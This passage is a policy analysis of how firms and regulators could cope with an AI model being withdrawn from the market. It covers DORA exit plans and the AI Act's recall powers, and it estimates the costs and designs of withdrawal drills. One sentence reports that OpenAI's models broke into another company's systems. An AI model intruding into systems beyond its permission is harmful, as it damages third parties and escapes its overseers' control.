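Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. Any outside company that provides them with software, cloud computing or data analysis counts as a technology provider, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, so a company selling access to an AI model would normally qualify.

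Firms need a sufficiently tested exit plan for each service that supports a critical or important function. They also keep a register of their technology contracts. For those services, they rate the supplier in the register on a four-step scale from easily substitutable to not substitutable, and record whether an exit plan exists, how hard it would be to bring the work back in-house, and how much damage losing the service would do. These entries closely match the yardstick's inputs, except that the ratings are in words instead of days or euros.

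European supervisors used the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They applied four criteria, including how hard each supplier would be to replace (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025), and published a first list of 19 suppliers in November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Supervisors check whether these suppliers manage their own risks well, which makes a failure less likely but doesn't show whether banks could operate without them.

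Exit plans under DORA mostly cover switching suppliers. A bank can satisfy the rules by showing that it could move from one AI model to another. If regulators withdrew both models, the plan would be useful only if it included a way to do the work without either. Plans can also fail together. If 80 banks name the same alternative supplier, each plan may look sound, but the supplier might be unable to take them all on in the same week.

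### Who can order a model off the market?

The EU has clearer powers over AI models than most governments. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

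These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as did fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company sells €4 billion a year in Europe, a single fine could cost it less than leaving the market for a year, though defying the Commission would have other consequences.

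On September 11 a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents, said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission's formal steps have been milder. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

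The office may struggle to judge when a withdrawal is necessary. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems.

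National authorities have separate powers over high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. *Article 83* (AI Act Service Desk) lets them recall or withdraw a system if its provider fails to fix formal problems, such as missing documents. But amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, so the authorities have little to enforce yet. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their main contact for enforcement.

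In the United States, critics called the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models "ad hoc" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026). Anthropic has since told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, 2026). A court would provide an independent check on the government, but could take too long in an emergency.

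None of these powers can retrieve every copy of a model that its developer has published. According to Barnett, the best such models take up about one terabyte, which somebody with a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over two hours. Article 93 also lets the Commission order a model's withdrawal without requiring anyone to prepare a fallback first, so hospitals and companies would have to cope with the result.

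### What a withdrawal drill would have to show

A useful drill would test whether an organization can keep an essential service above its minimum level until a replacement is ready. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for effective intervention, such as independent fallbacks and a tested transition, are a good starting point, but the drill has to measure whether the organization meets them.

The organization would first have to find all the AI it uses. Turning off the chatbot on employees' computers is easy, but models may also run in accounting software, a supplier's help desk or the tool that checks for fraud. If these stay on, the drill tests only part of a class withdrawal. Where switching them off would be dangerous, staff could run the fallback alongside the AI and compare the results, as the IRS planned to do with its old and new tax engines.

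The drill should last long enough for people to run out of easy ways to cope, such as postponing work or borrowing colleagues from another department. The insurers in the example don't exceed the 30-day waiting limit until day 20, so a two-day drill would miss the problem. A drill in a quiet month could also miss it if most claims arrive after winter storms.

Speed is easier to measure than quality. If people make mistakes on 2% of claims with AI and 4% without it, the drill needs about 1,100 claims processed each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a change in rare but serious mistakes would take many more, so organizers should also plant difficult cases and see whether staff catch them. Programmers should have to diagnose and repair a fault in AI-written code without AI, because a week in which nothing breaks is little evidence that they could.

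Regular practice might improve the fallback as well as measure it. In Park and colleagues' simulation, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill as they would otherwise have had, but little evidence supports the model.

A successful drill at one company can't show that a whole sector would cope. If ten insurers each plan to hire the same 200 retired claims assessors, each could pass its own drill, but nine would fail in a real sector-wide withdrawal. Regulators would need to run some drills jointly, or at least compare the plans.

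Joint drills would be expensive, but probably much cheaper than discovering the problem during a withdrawal. Testing 5% of the insurers' work for a week, with a fallback that covers 40% of it, would cost about $10.5 million in lost output. If the results helped raise coverage to 50%, a later two-year withdrawal would cost $3.65 billion less. Before counting the cost of the improvements, the drill would be worthwhile if the chance of such a withdrawal were above about 0.3%.
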